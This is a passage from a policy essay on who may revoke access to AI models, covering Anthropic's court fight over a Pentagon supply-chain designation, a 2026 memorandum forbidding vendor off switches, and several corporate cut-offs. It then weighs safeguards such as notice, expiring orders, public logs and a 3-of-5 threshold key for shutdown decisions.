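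On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors who rely on Claude at risk.

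### A rule against vendors' off switches

On 5 June 2026, President Trump adopted a general policy to address the Pentagon's fear. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions. It also requires that companies be unable to materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

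It is unclear whether a company may keep an off switch that works only with the government's consent. The memorandum could rule out any such switch, since its phrase about approval may apply only to modifications. The White House's accompanying summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also applies the prior-approval condition to disabling a system. That version is better for safety because it leaves room for a switch that needs both parties' consent.

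Agencies are to enforce the policy through their contracts and end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated it. An agency may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The memorandum denies vendors the power to shut off AI systems but preserves it for the government. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is reasonable in wartime, when a company's mistake or change of heart could cost soldiers their lives. But the vendor, the party most likely to discover a flaw, may be unable to act on it. If Anthropic found that a Claude model behaved dangerously in certain situations, it could warn the Pentagon but could not check whether those situations were arising or stop the model. Safety would then depend on officials accepting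 a warning from a company they had called untrustworthy.

A vendor can cut off a military customer if it keeps control of the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. People who object to such surveillance will probably approve of the revocation, while a defence ministry is more likely to see it as a foreign company interfering with its intelligence work.

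### The prosecutor's email and other disputed cut-offs

Microsoft was also involved in a dispute about what counts as revocation. In February 2025 the US sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's leaders. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection".

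Both versions can be true if Khan lost his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. Microsoft's statement did not make clear whether the company or the court took the final step. The result was the same for Khan either way, but it matters a great deal to other customers whether Microsoft disconnects people itself or leaves that decision to their employer.

AI companies have cut off rivals for a mix of safety, contractual and competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to prioritise lasting partnerships.

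In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, according to WIRED. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing services. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was industry standard and useful for safety. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety tests and comparisons. That would reduce the harm to outside scrutiny, but OpenAI would still need its competitor's permission to test Claude.

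The following month, Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. It argued that governments there could force these companies to share data, and that the companies could use Claude to help military projects or train rival models. The first two are security concerns, while preventing the last also protects Anthropic's business. The rule is easy to apply if ownership is public, but it excludes a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore regardless of how it behaves.

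The same organisations have both exercised the power to revoke and tried to protect themselves from it.

| Organisation | Power it has used or claimed | Protection it has sought |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from Fable 5 | Forbids vendors to disable its own military AI |
| European Union | Can demand the recall of a model | Exempts military and national security systems from the Act |
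| Anthropic | Cut off OpenAI and Chinese-owned companies | Sued when the government excluded it from federal work |
| Microsoft | Disabled services for an Israeli military unit | Promised to fight orders to suspend its European services |

These positions aren't all hypocritical, because a company that refuses to sell to a competitor has far less power than a government that forbids thousands of contractors to deal with a supplier. But two parties cannot both have sole control over whether the same copy runs. The US order against Fable 5 came a week after NSPM-11, and Just Security observes that the order made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids vendors to do to the United States.

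### Whether cut-offs drive users to open weights

Wrongful cut-offs could make later, justified ones less effective by driving customers to open-weight models. Suppose each wrongful cut-off permanently drives away 5% of a provider's remaining customers. After five, about 23% of the original customers would be gone, and a justified sixth cut-off would not reach them. The share might be higher among people who plan to misuse a model, because they have the most reason to expect a cut-off.

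*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that US restrictions will encourage other countries to rely more on open weights. It cites Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on the Chinese open-weight model Qwen, and regional efforts such as Latin America's Latam-GPT. It also mentions an EU package on technological sovereignty and a British coalition that includes the arms maker BAE Systems and plans a "fully sovereign" model.

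Most of this is weak evidence that abuse of revocation makes people switch. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, four months before the Fable 5 order. The British and European plans became public around the time of the order, but such projects take months to prepare. Countries also want models that handle their languages well, cost less or create local jobs. A sovereign model can still be revocable. If the British coalition keeps its model on its own servers, the US can no longer cut off British users, but the British government or the companies still can.

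Customers who have moved are more informative. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. This fits the theory well, because the court was under continuing threat of US sanctions, had reason to fear losing access, and chose software it could keep running without an American supplier's permission. But most organisations have a much weaker motive to switch, and office software is easier to replace than a leading AI model.

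The Israeli unit is a counterexample. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to the cloud of Amazon, another American company that could cut it off. A customer who wants the convenience of a hosted service may prefer a more sympathetic provider to running its own systems. In the Fable 5 case, GLM's share of traffic on OpenRouter rose after the shutdown, but a cheap new release explains at least part of the increase.

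Chinese AI companies evidently expect some customers to move to them after a cut-off. They advertised discounts and help with switching when OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and again when Anthropic announced its ownership rule. These offers don't show how many customers accepted.

A cut-off gives customers a good reason to find a second supplier, and some of those most exposed will choose software they control. But there is not yet evidence that wrongful revocation has caused a large movement to open-weight models. A better test would compare organisations that lost access with similar ones that did not, checking a year later which models each group was using. A temporary rise in another model's traffic doesn't show whether customers have left or are waiting for the service to return.

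### Grounds, notice and appeal

The simplest safeguard is to require the authority to state its reasons. EU product law requires authorities to give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The AI Act extends these protections to model providers, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. An authority can still give a false reason, but a court can test it once it is in writing. Judge Lin could compare Michael's memorandum with what Anthropic was technically able to do, and the main argument failed.

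EU law also gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Notice would have been useful in the Pentagon's case, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. The Pentagon had already planned to keep using Claude for six months, so it could probably have waited two weeks for an answer.

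Notice is less suitable when a provider suspects someone of misusing a model. The provider should suspend the account at once, before hearing any objection. This exception for urgency is necessary but easy to abuse. The D.C. Circuit accepted the exception partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and it treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required notice procedure as harmless.

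An appeal helps only if it is decided soon enough. Judge Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the designation, and the D.C. Circuit's came after 206. A small company could go bankrupt in that time. A temporary injunction from Judge Lin partly protected Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a war. Customers of a private vendor often have even less protection, because a contract may let the vendor end access without independent review.

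### Orders that expire and public logs

When an order has an end date, the authority must act to keep it in force. Suppose a government can suspend a model for 30 days and must publish new reasons to extend the suspension. If officials lose interest or cannot support their claim, access returns without a lawsuit. The designation of Anthropic had no end date, and President Trump's reported remark in June that the company was no longer a national security threat did not lift it. NSPM-11's exceptions expire but its restrictions do not, which is the opposite of what this safeguard requires.

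If a suspension expires automatically, access to a harmful model may return because an official missed a deadline. With heartbeat credentials for AI agents, access instead ends unless someone renews it. That default is better when a mistaken grant would be catastrophic, while an expiring suspension is better when the authority is more likely to suspend a model wrongly than to forget a renewal. A government could use both by letting ordinary suspensions lapse after 30 days but requiring an explicit decision to restore a model that an independent test had found dangerous.

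A public log would record who ordered each revocation, when, on what legal ground and for how long. It wouldn't have to describe the flaw, since a description could help attackers. Web browsers already rely on public logs of certificates, which let outsiders notice when an authority has issued one it shouldn't have. A similar log would have shown whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan. Over several years, it could also reveal whether an authority cut off its critics more often than other companies with similar faults. The reports on exceptions under NSPM-11 go only to White House advisers, so outsiders can't use them to check for such abuse.

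An official can telephone a company and ask it to withdraw a model "voluntarily", as US officials reportedly did before the Fable 5 order. A log won't include such a request unless someone enters it. Requiring companies to log these requests would help, but a company that depends on government contracts may be reluctant to comply.

### A key shared among five holders

The safeguards so far constrain a single authority, but the power to revoke can also be divided among several. Cryptographers can split a signing key into five shares so that any three holders can produce a valid signature together, but two cannot. A provider could keep one share and give the others to a regulator, an independent auditor, a customers' representative and a foreign safety institute. Its servers would then withdraw a model only if at least three of the five signed the order.

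If revoking access requires signatures from three of five key holders, one corrupt official or vengeful executive can't do it alone. But three holders can collude to revoke access wrongly, and any three who refuse to sign can block an urgent revocation.

Requiring more signatures makes a wrongful revocation harder, but it also makes a necessary one easier to block. The probabilities below assume that each holder independently has a 10% chance of supporting a wrongful revocation and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one.

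| Signatures required | Colluders needed to revoke wrongly | Refusals needed to block | Chance that a wrongful proposal succeeds | Chance that a necessary one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

A single holder with the same error rates would be wrong 10% of the time in each direction, so a 3-of-5 key looks more than ten times as reliable, but this assumes the holders make mistakes independently. If there is also a 5% chance that a government pressures all five into supporting a wrongful revocation, the chance of a wrongful revocation rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. The choice of holders therefore matters more than the cryptography. If three of them are American companies or agencies, for example, a single US order could be enough to revoke access or to block a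 revocation.

Collecting signatures also takes time, so a provider could let two holders suspend a model for 72 hours, after which access would return unless a third agreed to extend the suspension. In the example, this would lower the chance that holders block an emergency suspension to 0.05%, but the chance of a wrongful suspension would still be 8.1%. The rules would have to stop the same two holders from starting a new suspension every three days.

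A more basic weakness is that the provider controls the servers. It can ignore the key and switch them off, and a government can order it to. The key prevents wrongful revocation only if someone else can keep the model running, such as an operator in another country with its own copy of the weights. Customers would then be much safer from a single government or company, but the weights could also leak from the second site. Each operator would also have to obey valid shutdown orders, even ones its own government opposed.
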